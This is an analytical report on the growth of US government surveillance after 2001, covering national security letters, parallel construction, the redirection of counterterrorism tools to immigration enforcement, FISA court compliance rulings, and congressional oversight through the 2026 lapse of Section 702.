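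In March 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, published a review of the FBI's use of national security letters. He found that the number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to about 39,000 in 2003 and 56,000 in 2004, then fell to about 47,000 in 2005. One letter can contain many requests, and much of the 2004 peak came from a single investigation in which the FBI used nine letters to find out who held some 11,000 phone numbers. The share of requests that came from investigations of US persons rose from 39 per cent in 2003 to 53 per cent in 2005.

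Fine's staff then checked 77 investigation files in four field offices. In 17 of them, or 22 per cent, they found at least one possible violation that the FBI had not identified or reported. The files also contained more letters than the FBI's central database recorded, so the figures the FBI gave Congress were too low.

His most serious finding concerned the FBI's "exigent letters". Between 2003 and 2005, a headquarters unit sent more than 700 of them to three phone companies, asking for records on about 3,000 phone numbers. The letters typically claimed that there was an emergency and that agents had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas. Often there was no emergency, and no one had asked for a subpoena. The companies handed over the records anyway. A 2010 review found that the FBI had also improperly obtained phone records of reporters at The New York Times and The Washington Post while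 investigating a leak.

Fine blamed carelessness, confusion, poor training and weak supervision. He did not find that agents had knowingly sought records they were not entitled to. FBI officials told him that the letters were indispensable, mainly because phone and bank records helped them decide whom to investigate further and whom to rule out.

In 2006, the FISA court twice declined to approve an FBI request under Section 215 because it raised First Amendment concerns. Fine's separate 2008 report on Section 215 found that the FBI then used national security letters to seek information in the same investigation, relying on the same facts. DOJ OIG, his former office, later released less redacted versions of that report and the 2007 review after The New York Times sued.

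These findings concern illegal collection more than a change of purpose. Nearly all the requests in Fine's review came from counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigations, as the law required. FBI rules did not require agents to delete the records of people they had cleared, and agents loaded much of the information into databases that thousands of officials could search. When field offices later referred the targets of terrorism investigations for prosecution, the charges were often for ordinary crimes such as fraud, immigration offences or money laundering. Prosecutors may have chosen those charges because they were easier to prove against real terrorism suspects, or because the suspects turned out not to be terrorists. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

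The FBI still relies on national security letters. ODNI reports that the FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 of them a year from 2023 to 2025. The letters contained more than 29,000 requests in each of those years, over three times as many as in 2000.

### Drug cases built on concealed leads

In August 2013, two months after the first Snowden stories, Reuters reported on a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) called the Special Operations Division. About two dozen agencies worked with it, including the NSA, the CIA and the FBI. The unit gathered leads from intelligence intercepts, wiretaps, informants and a large database of phone records, and passed them to police and federal agents across the country. Under instructions in documents that Reuters obtained, those agents were to keep the unit's role out of their reports, court testimony and discussions with prosecutors.

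To do this, the agents used what they called "parallel construction". One former agent described being told to look for a particular vehicle at a particular truck stop at a particular time. The agents would then ask state police to find a reason to stop the vehicle and have a dog sniff it for drugs. If the officers found drugs, the official account of the case began with the traffic stop, and the court file contained nothing about an intercept.

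DEA officials told Reuters that the practice was legal, decades old and in almost daily use. They said it protected informants and secret methods, and that the evidence in court was real because agents had found it independently. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge, told Reuters that it sounded as if agents were "phonying up investigations". She thought such secrecy might be justified in national security cases but not in ordinary ones.

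Gertner's objection matters because defendants cannot challenge surveillance they don't know about. If an agent hides the origin of a lead from the prosecutor, the prosecutor cannot disclose it to the defence or give the notice that FISA requires. In a 2019 review of the DEA's bulk data programmes, the Justice Department's inspector general accepted that agents could legitimately build a separate case to protect a source. But he also criticised DEA training materials that might have led agents to withhold information that courts require the government to disclose.

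Nobody has published a count of the cases that began this way. According to Reuters, the Special Operations Division's phone database held about a billion records and some 10,000 officers could use it, but these figures measure the system's size, not how many intelligence leads it produced. Most of the records came from subpoenas, arrests and search warrants, not from the NSA. The government also set up the division in 1994, seven years before the attacks, to fight Latin American drug cartels. The division's work is therefore weak evidence that counterterrorism surveillance spread into drug policing after 2001, but stronger evidence that intelligence can enter ordinary criminal cases without defendants or judges knowing.

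Official figures don't show whether this still happens. ODNI counted twelve criminal proceedings between 2023 and 2025 in which prosecutors gave notice that they would use FISA information, and none of the notices involved Section 702. Section 702 data may have played no part in any prosecution, or investigators may have used it for leads and then found other evidence to present in court.

### Immigration and political groups in 2025 and 2026

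The FBI leads about 200 Joint Terrorism Task Forces, up from 35 before the 2001 attacks. Its agents work on them with other federal officers and local police. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a memorandum from Emil Bove, then acting deputy attorney general, told the task forces to help carry out the president's immigration policies. It also told the FBI, the DEA and other Justice Department agencies to search their files for identifying information on people in the country illegally and give it to the Department of Homeland Security. The instruction covered the agencies' files in general, so it could include records that agents had gathered in terrorism cases.

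The FBI also moved agents to immigration enforcement. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that nearly a quarter of the bureau's agents were working on it, based on figures that Senator Mark Warner had obtained. Earlier that year, the FBI had moved some counterterrorism agents back from immigration work because officials feared retaliation for American air strikes on Iran.

Air passenger data is the clearest case of counterterrorism data being put to another use. Since the September 11 attacks, the government has checked travellers' names against a terrorist watch list, and airlines now send passenger details to the Transportation Security Administration before each flight for that check. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that the agency had been giving immigration officers lists of passengers several times a week since March. The officers compared the names with those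 of people facing deportation and could then make arrests at the airport. Officials defended the practice by saying that people in the country illegally should fly only to leave it.

On 25 September 2025, fifteen days after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate people and organisations involved in political violence, including their funders. It also associates such violence with beliefs including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and extremism on migration, race and gender.

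The administration argues in the memorandum that recent attacks came from organised campaigns, not isolated crimes. It says investigators should therefore break up the networks behind them before more people are hurt. It cites Kirk's killing, the attempts on Trump's life and attacks on immigration officers. Some of the violence is undisputed. On 4 July 2025 a group attacked an immigration detention centre in Texas and a police officer was shot in the neck. Federal prosecutors later brought terrorism charges. The government says it is pursuing violence and those who pay for it, and that its actions remain subject to existing law.

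Civil liberties groups object mainly to the list of beliefs. Opposing capitalism is lawful, and so is funding a group that opposes it. These critics fear that agents will start from the opinion and look for a crime, as the FBI did with civil rights and anti-war groups in the 1960s. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but does not make it a separate crime, and it does not let the government ban domestic groups as terrorist organisations the way it can ban foreign ones. Attorney General Pam Bondi nevertheless ordered the FBI in December 2025 to compile a list of groups involved in acts that might amount to domestic terrorism.

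There is less evidence about how agents have acted on these instructions than about the instructions themselves. In January 2026 an immigration officer in Maine told a woman who was filming him that she would go into a database and was now considered a domestic terrorist. The Department of Homeland Security denied keeping such a database. The officer's remark suggests how the people carrying out an instruction about terrorism may understand it, but one remark cannot show that the database exists.

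The memorandum did not change the rules for Section 702. An agent searching the data for an American still needs facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence. A purely domestic protest group would not normally meet that standard, but a claimed foreign connection might. The memorandum tells investigators to look at foreign funding and influence, and in November 2025 the State Department designated four left-wing groups in Germany, Italy and Greece as foreign terrorist organisations. An American in contact with one of them could become a plausible subject for a foreign intelligence search. Analysts had already given foreign influence as their reason for several of the improper searches of 2020 and 2021.

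The safeguards against such searches are mostly internal. The FBI's deputy director must now generally approve searches for politicians, candidates, political organisations or journalists, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deputy director works for an administration that has made investigating left-wing networks a priority. ODNI's public count of zero is also limited to cases in the FBI's criminal division against Americans who are not considered a national security threat. It probably would not include an investigation that the FBI classed as domestic terrorism.

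### Which uses broke the rules

The improper Section 702 searches and the exigent letters broke written rules. Auditors could check each search or letter against those rules, and the FBI eventually accepted that it had gone wrong. But until 2024, an agent with a sound factual basis could lawfully search foreign intelligence data for evidence of any crime.

By contrast, agents who used delayed-notice warrants against drug dealers broke no rule, because Congress did not limit the warrants to terrorism cases when it passed the Patriot Act in 2001. This use was therefore within the approved purpose, even if many voters had understood the act as a law about terrorism. It was still by far the largest use outside terrorism for which good figures exist. Drug cases accounted for roughly 12,000 of these warrants in fiscal 2023, while the FBI reported opening no ordinary criminal investigations of Americans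 from Section 702 data in calendar 2023.

The law allows agencies to pass on evidence of crime, but concealing the source of a lead afterward can deprive a defendant of information the government owes them. It also makes violations hard to find. The 2025 redirection comes closest to drift. Officials used task forces and passenger data intended for counterterrorism for immigration work, without asking Congress for a new law. It is not yet known whether this will last beyond one administration, and courts may still find parts of it unlawful.

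Better training and audits can reduce searches that lack a factual basis. They would not affect the drug warrants or the reassigned task forces, because officials in those cases were following their instructions.

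## Why did the FISA court not stop the expansion?

The NSA needed a judge's permission to collect phone records in bulk and to run Section 702, whereas officials needed none to send airline passenger lists to immigration officers. The FISA court could have ended either NSA programme by declining to renew it, but never did. Several times its judges learned that an agency had been breaking the rules for years, and each time they tightened the rules and let collection continue. They did so partly because of how the court works and partly because they accepted officials' assurances that the programmes were vital.

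### How the court works

The chief justice of the United States chooses the court's eleven judges from the federal trial courts, and they take turns hearing requests, usually for a week at a time. The government normally sends a draft application first. A lawyer on the court's staff studies it, questions the Justice Department and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge may then approve the request, ask for changes or hold a hearing.

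Judges also hear only one side when police apply for search warrants, but a suspect who is later charged can challenge the warrant. Most people under foreign intelligence surveillance never find out about it. A judge who signs an ordinary warrant also usually applies settled law to one person, whereas the FISA court decided in secret, with no opposing lawyer, what "facility", "relevant" and "targeting" meant.

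Those decisions were also hard to appeal. A three-judge court of review hears appeals from the FISA court, and the Supreme Court can review its decisions. But when the government won, only the company that received the order could object. Yahoo objected under the Protect America Act and lost. Judge Claire Eagan noted in August 2013 that no company had ever challenged an order to hand over phone records in bulk.

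The court's task had also changed, from judging individual targets to reviewing the procedures that agency staff apply to everyone they target under Section 702. In 2025 the court issued three Section 702 orders, one of them a refusal (ODNI, 2026), while the agencies had almost 350,000 targets. To judge whether such a programme is lawful, a judge has to know what thousands of employees will do and how a set of databases will work in practice, but the court has no inspectors to check.

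The FISA court has considerable powers on paper, but its supervision depends on what the agencies notice and report. ODNI notes that the court can require a report on every breach the agencies identify, hold hearings, order remedies, and limit or end the government's authority to collect. Few judges supervise an ordinary warrant so closely after signing it. But *FISA Violations*, a critics' summary of past breaches, points out that the court has no independent way to check compliance.

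### The approval figures

Between 1979 and 2012 the FISA court approved about 33,900 applications and refused 11. Critics often cite those totals as proof that the court was a rubber stamp.

Judge Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, answered them in letters to senators in 2013. He explained that the totals covered only final applications, and that the government often changed or dropped a draft after hearing that a judge would not approve it. His staff had begun to count the changes, and found that the judges' questions or decisions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters before the court from July to September 2013. The count covered only that quarter, soon after the Snowden disclosures.

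Later statistics support Walton's point. Congress required fuller reporting in 2015, and the published figures now include drafts that the government withdrew after learning that a judge would refuse them. In 2017 the court handled 1,614 applications. It refused 26 outright and 50 in part, and modified 391, so nearly three in ten were not approved as proposed.

Neither set of figures is much help in assessing the expansion, because almost all the applications concerned individual targets. The phone records programme needed only 35 approvals in its first seven years, and one yearly package of certifications can cover all of Section 702. A court could scrutinise every wiretap and still allow a very large increase in surveillance by approving a few programme orders.

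### The alert list of 2009

The judges who approved the phone records programme relied heavily on the condition that a number had to pass a suspicion test before analysts could search with it. On 9 January 2009 Justice Department lawyers asked at an NSA briefing about the agency's "alert list", according to the memorandum that the U.S. government (2009) later gave the court. Six days after the briefing, the department reported that the NSA had been breaking the condition.

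The alert list contained phone numbers that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the new call records and flagged any matches. By 15 January the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, or 11 per cent, had met the required standard. Analysts were supposed to search further into the records only with approved numbers, so a match alone did not let them trace an unapproved number's contacts. But the court's rules covered any access to the records, including these comparisons, which the software had been making since the court first approved the programme in May 2006.

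The NSA blamed a misunderstanding by some of its staff, who had believed that the condition applied only to "archived" records, meaning those already in certain databases. Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), issued on 2 March, that this interpretation "strains credulity". It would have let the NSA choose when to comply with the court's condition, because the NSA itself decided when to archive a record.

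The judges had not known about the problem because the NSA had misdescribed the list to them. In its first report, in August 2006, the NSA stated that every foreign number on the list had met the standard, and that the American numbers were either approved by the court or in direct contact with a qualifying foreign one. It repeated versions of this description in every report up to December 2008. An agency lawyer had circulated the 2006 draft and asked the recipients to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA later told Walton that no single person had fully understood the technical design of the system. If so, its sworn descriptions were unreliable even when the people who signed them were honest.

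The alert list was one of several breaches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had approved. The NSA gave them more training and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access to the records deliberately. That winter, two analysts searched with another 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009, an engineering review ordered by the NSA's director found a second automated tool that had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

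Walton concluded that the protections had been violated so often that they had "never functioned effectively". He explained that nearly all the records belonged to people the FBI was not investigating, which would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse the collection. Judges had approved it anyway because officials swore it was vital and because strict rules limited access to the records. Since those rules had failed, the legal case for the programme now rested only on the officials' word.

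Walton let the collection continue. He thought stopping it would be imprudent while officials insisted that national security depended on it, and earlier judges had held that the collection was lawful if the NSA followed the rules. But he barred analysts from searching the records unless the court approved each number or somebody's life was in imminent danger. He also demanded a full report on the engineering review and an explanation of what the programme had achieved. In September 2009 the court let the NSA approve numbers itself again.

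Walton's restriction was serious. For about six months, the court had to approve individual searches of a bulk database, which is the kind of decision it was created to make. This showed that a judge could insist on such approval, but the court chose not to keep the requirement once the NSA had repaired its systems.

### The upstream disclosure of 2011

On 2 May 2011 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for the first time that the NSA's upstream collection was acquiring whole bundles of data that could include messages unrelated to any target. According to an opinion by Judge John Bates of that court, the disclosure came in a letter that the government called a "clarification". The court had been approving Section 702 collection since 2008 without knowing about these bundles. The government had submitted papers for the 2011 renewal less than two weeks before the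 letter, according to the timeline in emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures*.

Bates ordered the government to answer questions in writing, and the NSA reviewed a sample of its data by hand. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a university database of court cases, 10 of 5,081 bundles containing several messages (about 0.2 per cent) included a message sent entirely within the United States. Reviewers could not classify another 224, which the government asked Bates to presume were foreign. But because upstream collection was so large, Bates found that the NSA was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic messages.

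His opinion is also the source of the widely repeated figure that PRISM accounts for 91 per cent of Section 702 internet communications. Savage (2017), in *Don’t cite the Prism v. Upstream collection numbers*, advised specialists to stop citing the figure.

According to Georgetown Law's summary of the ruling, Bates held on 3 October 2011 that the NSA's rules for the mixed bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In a footnote he complained that this was the "third instance in less than three years" of a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. Lawfare observed that he gave the government some credit for disclosing the error.

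The NSA rewrote its rules within a month. It separated out some of the riskier bundles and required extra checks before an analyst could use a single message from the others. If a message was not to or from a target and involved an American or someone in the United States, the analyst could use it only to protect against an immediate threat to life. The NSA also cut the normal storage period for upstream data from five years to two. Bates approved the changes on 30 November, and collection continued "without interruption", according to a later FISA court opinion.

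Of the FISA court's rulings on the NSA, this one best fits the way the court's defenders describe its work. A judge found part of a programme unconstitutional, refused to approve it and obtained better rules in eight weeks. He could do so only because the government had written to him about it, nearly three years after the collection began.

### The "lack of candor" of 2016 and 2017

The rules that followed Bates's ruling barred NSA analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans, because that data was the most likely to contain domestic messages. On 24 October 2016, the government reported "significant noncompliance" with this ban to the court, which was due to decide on the annual certifications two days later.

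The NSA's inspector general had examined one part of the problem, where analysts had searched the upstream data using the identifiers of Americans already under surveillance through separate court orders. According to Lawfare, this problem was "widespread at all periods of review". Outsiders cannot tell how large the breach was because the court blacked out the numbers of analysts and searches. The ban on such searches dated from 2011, so they could have gone on improperly for up to five years.

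At a hearing on 26 October 2016, the court blamed the government's failure to report the problem sooner on an institutional "lack of candor". Judge Rosemary Collyer repeated the criticism in her April 2017 opinion. The court was objecting to the delay, because the NSA's own auditors had found improper searches before anyone told the judges.

Collyer kept the previous year's certifications in force while the court extended its deadline twice, first to January and then to April 2017, according to ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*. The government first tried to fix the problem, then gave up collecting messages "about" a target in amended procedures submitted on 30 March, which are listed in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017). The NSA also promised to delete most of the upstream internet data it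 already held. Collyer approved the new package on 26 April.

This was a bigger cut in collection than Walton or Bates had obtained. The government proposed it, but probably would not have if Collyer had simply renewed the certifications in October. The same package ended the ban on searching upstream data for Americans and let analysts run such searches on the remaining data under PRISM's rules. A kind of search that had broken the rules in 2016 was therefore lawful in 2017, though in a smaller pool of messages.

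### Outside advisers

After the Snowden disclosures, Congress tried to make the court's proceedings less one-sided. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 required the court to name at least five outside experts who could serve as an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court". When an application raises a new or significant question of law, the court must appoint an amicus unless it finds that doing so would not be appropriate. The amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain the technology, but doesn't represent the people under surveillance and cannot appeal on their behalf.

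The court handles most applications for individual targets without an amicus. In the larger annual reviews of Section 702, some judges appointed one and others did not. The court appointed an amicus in 2015 but rejected her argument that the FBI's searches for evidence of crime were unlawful. Judge Collyer appointed none in 2017, although her review involved difficult technical problems with upstream collection. Marcy Wheeler argued at emptywheel that Collyer badly needed the help and ignored a clear legal requirement to seek it.

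In the 2018 review, the amici argued that the FBI was not keeping the records of US-person queries that Congress had required earlier that year. Judge James Boasberg agreed and refused to approve the FBI's procedures. The government appealed, lost in the court of review in July 2019, and had to change its record-keeping. Boasberg might have noticed the problem on his own, but he had help from lawyers whose job was to look for it.

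RISAA, the 2024 renewal law, made amici mandatory in every annual Section 702 review, according to PCLOB staff. The court can also appoint more than one at a time. An amicus can test the government's legal arguments and ask how a system works, but has no more power than the judge to inspect an NSA database. Of the problems described above, the 2018 dispute over written procedures was the easiest for an outside lawyer to find. An amicus in 2006 might have objected to the secret interpretation of "relevant", but would probably have read the same inaccurate description of the alert list as everyone else.

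### The refusals of 2025

The court refused the government twice in early 2025. In January it rejected a surveillance technique that officials wanted to use under an individual order, because the proposed use did not meet FISA's requirements, according to ODNI (2025). The published opinion is redacted. On 20 February the court turned down the first certification for collecting intelligence on the drug trade.

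The second refusal was narrow. The court found that the certification and procedures generally complied with FISA and the Fourth Amendment. According to ODNI, it objected because the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and keeping the data omitted FISA's stricter "necessary" test for information about Americans. The government added the test, and the court approved the certification on 9 April, seven weeks after refusing it.

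The court's refusal delayed the new collection and gave Americans better protection before it began. In 2009, 2011 and 2016, the court was responding to things that had already happened. This time it could act beforehand because the fault in the drugs certification was visible in the documents in front of the judge. The court had no authority to stop Section 702 from expanding into drugs, because Congress had already added drugs to the law.

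### The unpublished opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the court approved Section 702 collection for another year and, in the same ruling, objected to some of the tools analysts use to sort the data. The opinion is still secret, so the public knows about it only from officials, senators and journalists.

The objection concerns filters that let an analyst who has searched for a foreign target's messages narrow the results to those the target exchanged with one American. The search itself is not a US-person query, but the analyst ends up reading the same messages as someone who had searched for the American by name, without following the rules for such a search. The New York Times reported in April that the court regarded this as a US-person query and told the agencies to rebuild the tools, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon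 lapse* (2026). Nextgov/FCW did not independently confirm those details, but one of its own sources said the judge had raised concerns about filters used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies.

Official talking points obtained by the same outlet state more cautiously that the court found the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies". The government had until 16 April to fix the problem or appeal. It chose to appeal, according to an unnamed source in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

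According to VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), WIRED reported in October that the filters let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires. The intelligence agencies had told the public in March that 98.9 per cent of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules. That figure would not normally include searches that nobody recorded as US-person queries.

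The court had seen a similar tool before. The FBI's version let its staff select people who were in contact with a target and read their messages. The Justice Department found that each selection ran a new search of the raw data, and that the FBI had not kept enough records to show whether those searches were lawful. The Brennan Center dates the discovery to August 2024, four months after Congress tightened the rules on FBI searches. The FBI switched the tool off and later introduced a rebuilt version, according to VPNLab.io.

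RISAA gives the government 180 days to review significant FISA court opinions for release. In April, Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate intelligence committee, wrote that they expected this opinion to be published within 15 days so that it could inform the debate on renewing Section 702. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, presented their letter as a commitment, but it did not bind the administration. Cotton had objected when the Senate tried to pass a short extension of the law with a release requirement attached, according to The American Prospect (2026). The campaign group Demand Progress noted that the 15 days passed without publication.

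In July Todd Blanche, now the attorney general, answered "Yes" when senators asked in writing whether he would release the opinion by the 180-day deadline. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline passed on 13 September with the opinion still secret. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff then accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by 6 November. Wyden has said the opinion reveals "abuses of Americans' rights". Senator Dick Durbin, who has read it, told colleagues in June that it would change how they saw FISA.

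These senators favour tighter limits on Section 702, and nobody outside the government can check their descriptions against the opinion itself. The administration may have legitimate secrets to protect in an opinion about search tools, and its appeal could overturn part of the ruling, but neither reason explains why it missed a deadline that allows for redactions. On 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain the opinion. By then the statute had lapsed, and the opinion was the legal basis for continuing Section 702 collection.

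## Why did Congress and the watchdogs not stop it?

Congress could have ended any of these programmes by a majority vote. It writes the surveillance laws and funds the agencies, and unlike the FISA court, it can act without finding that anyone has broken a rule. But before the June 2013 leaks, most members knew little about the phone records programme. Afterwards, several attempts to restrict surveillance failed narrowly, and others passed one chamber but never became law. The inspectors general and PCLOB could read secret documents and publish what they found, but neither could order an agency to stop.

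### Briefings and reading rooms

Under Stellar Wind, the White House decided which members of Congress to tell. The inspectors general counted about 49 briefings between October 2001 and January 2007. Only 17 took place before The New York Times exposed part of the programme in December 2005. In the early briefings, officials mainly briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees, who could not discuss what they heard with colleagues or staff.

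Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand in July 2003 because he could not show the letter to a typist. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, without advice. He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure room. When he published the letter in 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, answered that Rockefeller had voiced support for the programme in the briefings.

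Participants also disagreed about a meeting on 10 March 2004, held a few hours before the visit to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Cheney told congressional leaders of both parties that the Justice Department was objecting to the programme. Alberto Gonzales later testified that the leaders agreed it should continue anyway, but three of the Democrats invited disputed his account. Briefings of this kind let the White House claim that Congress had consented, although the members who attended had no practical way to refuse.

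More members had a chance to learn about the phone records. In December 2009 the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a five-page classified paper that described the bulk collection and admitted serious compliance problems. The department asked the committees to let every member read it before Section 215 expired. The leaders of the Senate committee wrote to their colleagues on 23 February 2010, and the Senate extended the law by voice vote the next day. The House committee's chairman wrote to his colleagues on 24 February, and the House voted 315 to 97 for the extension on the 25th.

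A member who wanted to read the paper had to go to a secure room and could not take a copy away or discuss it with most staff. Neither committee has published how many members went. An updated paper arrived in February 2011, before the next renewal. The Senate committee again offered it to all senators, but the House committee did not pass it on and relied on briefings instead. More than 90 new members had joined the House that January. As a result, many of the members who voted on the renewal in May, which passed 250 to 153, had never been invited to read either version.

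### Wyden's warnings and Clapper's answer

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, knew how the government was interpreting Section 215 but could not reveal it in public. During the May 2011 debate he told the Senate that when Americans discovered the secret interpretation, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He and Senator Mark Udall proposed an amendment against secret interpretations of surveillance law, then withdrew it in return for a promise of a committee hearing. If Wyden had revealed the programme on the Senate floor, the Constitution would have protected him from prosecution, but the Senate could have punished or even expelled him.

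Senator Ron Wyden tried to get an official to disclose the NSA's phone records programme. In 2012 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had publicly dismissed the idea that his agency kept files on millions of Americans. At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper said. When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly." In fact, the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, under a programme the FISA court had been renewing for almost seven years.

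Clapper explained this answer in several ways after the Verizon order leaked. He first told a reporter he had meant that the NSA did not pore over Americans' emails. In a television interview that weekend, he said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could to a question that had no simple yes or no. He compared the NSA's records to a library and said that, to him, collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and opening it. (The NSA had used the word "acquire" in much the same way in 2004.) In a letter to the committee dated 21 June, he called his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking about the content of communications under Section 702. His general counsel, Robert Litt, later said that Clapper had forgotten the phone programme at that moment.

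These accounts are hard to reconcile. Choosing the "least untruthful" answer implies Clapper knew the true one, while the letter and Litt's version describe a mistake. Wyden's staff had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before, though Litt said Clapper never saw it. After the hearing, Wyden's staff gave the office a chance to correct the answer, but nobody corrected it publicly until the programme had leaked. Prosecutors brought no charge before the five-year time limit ran out in 2018.

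The committee's members had access to the secret record and could have known that Clapper's answer was wrong, whatever he intended. None of them corrected it in public either. Snowden later called the testimony his breaking point, although he had started downloading documents eleven months earlier.

### The votes after Snowden

Seven weeks after the Verizon order appeared, Representative Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, forced a House vote on an amendment to cut off money for the bulk collection of phone records. The White House opposed the amendment, and Alexander lobbied members at the Capitol. It failed by 217 votes to 205, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour, and would have passed if seven members had changed sides.

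Most of the later House votes concerned searches of Section 702 data for Americans' messages.

| House vote | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| July 2013 | Stop funding bulk phone records collection | 205 | 217 |
| June 2014 | Stop funding most searches for Americans without a warrant | 293 | 123 |
| June 2015 | The same | 255 | 174 |
| June 2016 | The same | 198 | 222 |
| January 2018 | Replace the renewal bill with one requiring warrants | 183 | 233 |
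| April 2024 | Require a warrant for most searches for Americans | 212 | 212 |

The House twice approved a restriction by large margins, as an amendment to a yearly defence spending bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version both times. The House voted on the same restriction again in June 2016, four days after a gunman who declared loyalty to Islamic State killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Opponents cited the attack, and the restriction received 57 fewer votes than it had a year earlier.

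The tie in 2024 defeated the warrant requirement because a motion in the House needs a majority. Speaker Mike Johnson voted against the requirement. He had criticized the FBI's searches while on the Judiciary Committee, but said the classified briefings he received as speaker had given him a different perspective. Those briefings may have contained good reasons, but the agencies that wanted to keep the searches chose what to include, and members who supported the requirement could not respond to evidence they had not seen.

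### The case that Congress knew and chose

Defenders of the programmes deny that the agencies deceived Congress. The intelligence committees exist so that a few members can examine secrets on behalf of the rest, and those committees received court opinions, compliance reports and regular briefings on both Section 215 and Section 702. Every senator could have read the paper on the phone records programme before voting in 2010 and 2011. Defenders blame the members who did not go to the reading room to see it.

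Their argument is stronger for the years after 2013. By then any voter could read about PRISM, and Congress still renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. Congress also changed the laws when it disliked what it saw, as when it ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026) reports that the 2024 renewal made 56 changes to Section 702, and that supporters and critics could not agree on what the resulting figures showed. Congress may have kept the power and added rules to it because that is what its members wanted.

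Comparing the two programmes helps show whether Congress allowed them out of ignorance or by choice. Congress extended Section 215 without changes while the interpretation that allowed bulk collection was secret. It came within a few votes of stopping the collection seven weeks after it became public, and banned it within two years, so secrecy probably protected that programme. Disclosure made much less difference to Section 702, whose main purpose was already in the statute. Its survival looks more like the result of Congress's choices, though Congress made several of them in the last days before a deadline, when members had little time to change the bill.

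### How sunsets worked in practice

A law normally stays in force unless critics find a majority to change it, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless supporters find a majority to renew it. In 2001, legislators who were uneasy about the Patriot Act accepted some of its powers on condition that they would expire, expecting that officials would then have to show evidence that the powers worked.

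Party leaders chose when to hold votes, and late votes favoured renewal. Section 702 was due to expire on 31 December 2012. The House had passed a five-year extension in September, but the Senate did not debate it until 27 December. Wyden proposed that the government estimate how many Americans' communications it had collected, and Senator Jeff Merkley proposed releasing the FISA court's important opinions or summaries of them. Any amendment would have sent the bill back to the House with three days left, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who managed the bill, cited the deadline in arguing against changes. Wyden's amendment failed by 52 votes to 43 and Merkley's by 54 to 37. The Senate then passed the extension unchanged.

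Leaders could also attach an extension to a bill that members did not want to defeat. In December 2023 they put a four-month extension of Section 702 into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Senate passed a longer renewal just after the new deadline, in the early hours of 20 April 2024. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, later said that a couple of major companies had threatened to stop cooperating during that delay, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Members who voted no risked blame if an attack followed, while constituents were unlikely ever to connect a yes vote with an improper search.

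Sunset clauses sometimes worked as intended. Section 215 lapsed for a day in June 2015 because the Senate could not agree to extend it unchanged. Supporters of surveillance accepted an end to bulk collection to get the rest of the law back. In March 2020 the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal, and the expanded business records power expired except for investigations already under way. By then the NSA had stopped using the narrower phone records system that replaced the original programme.

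### The lapse of 2026

RISAA set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders could not pass a long renewal in time because a group of their own members wanted a warrant requirement. Congress instead passed two short extensions that month, the second lasting until 12 June. The House approved a three-year renewal at the end of April, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

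By early June a three-year deal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement seemed possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no national security background and was known for pursuing the president's opponents over alleged mortgage fraud. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reported that Democrats who normally supported Section 702, including Warner, said they would not renew it while he was in line for the job. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans and all but seven Democrats voted against it.

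The repeal took effect automatically the next day, the first lapse since Congress passed the law in 2008. A dispute over who would control the data contributed at least as much to the lapse as any judgement on the programme. On 17 June, Trump added another condition, saying he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

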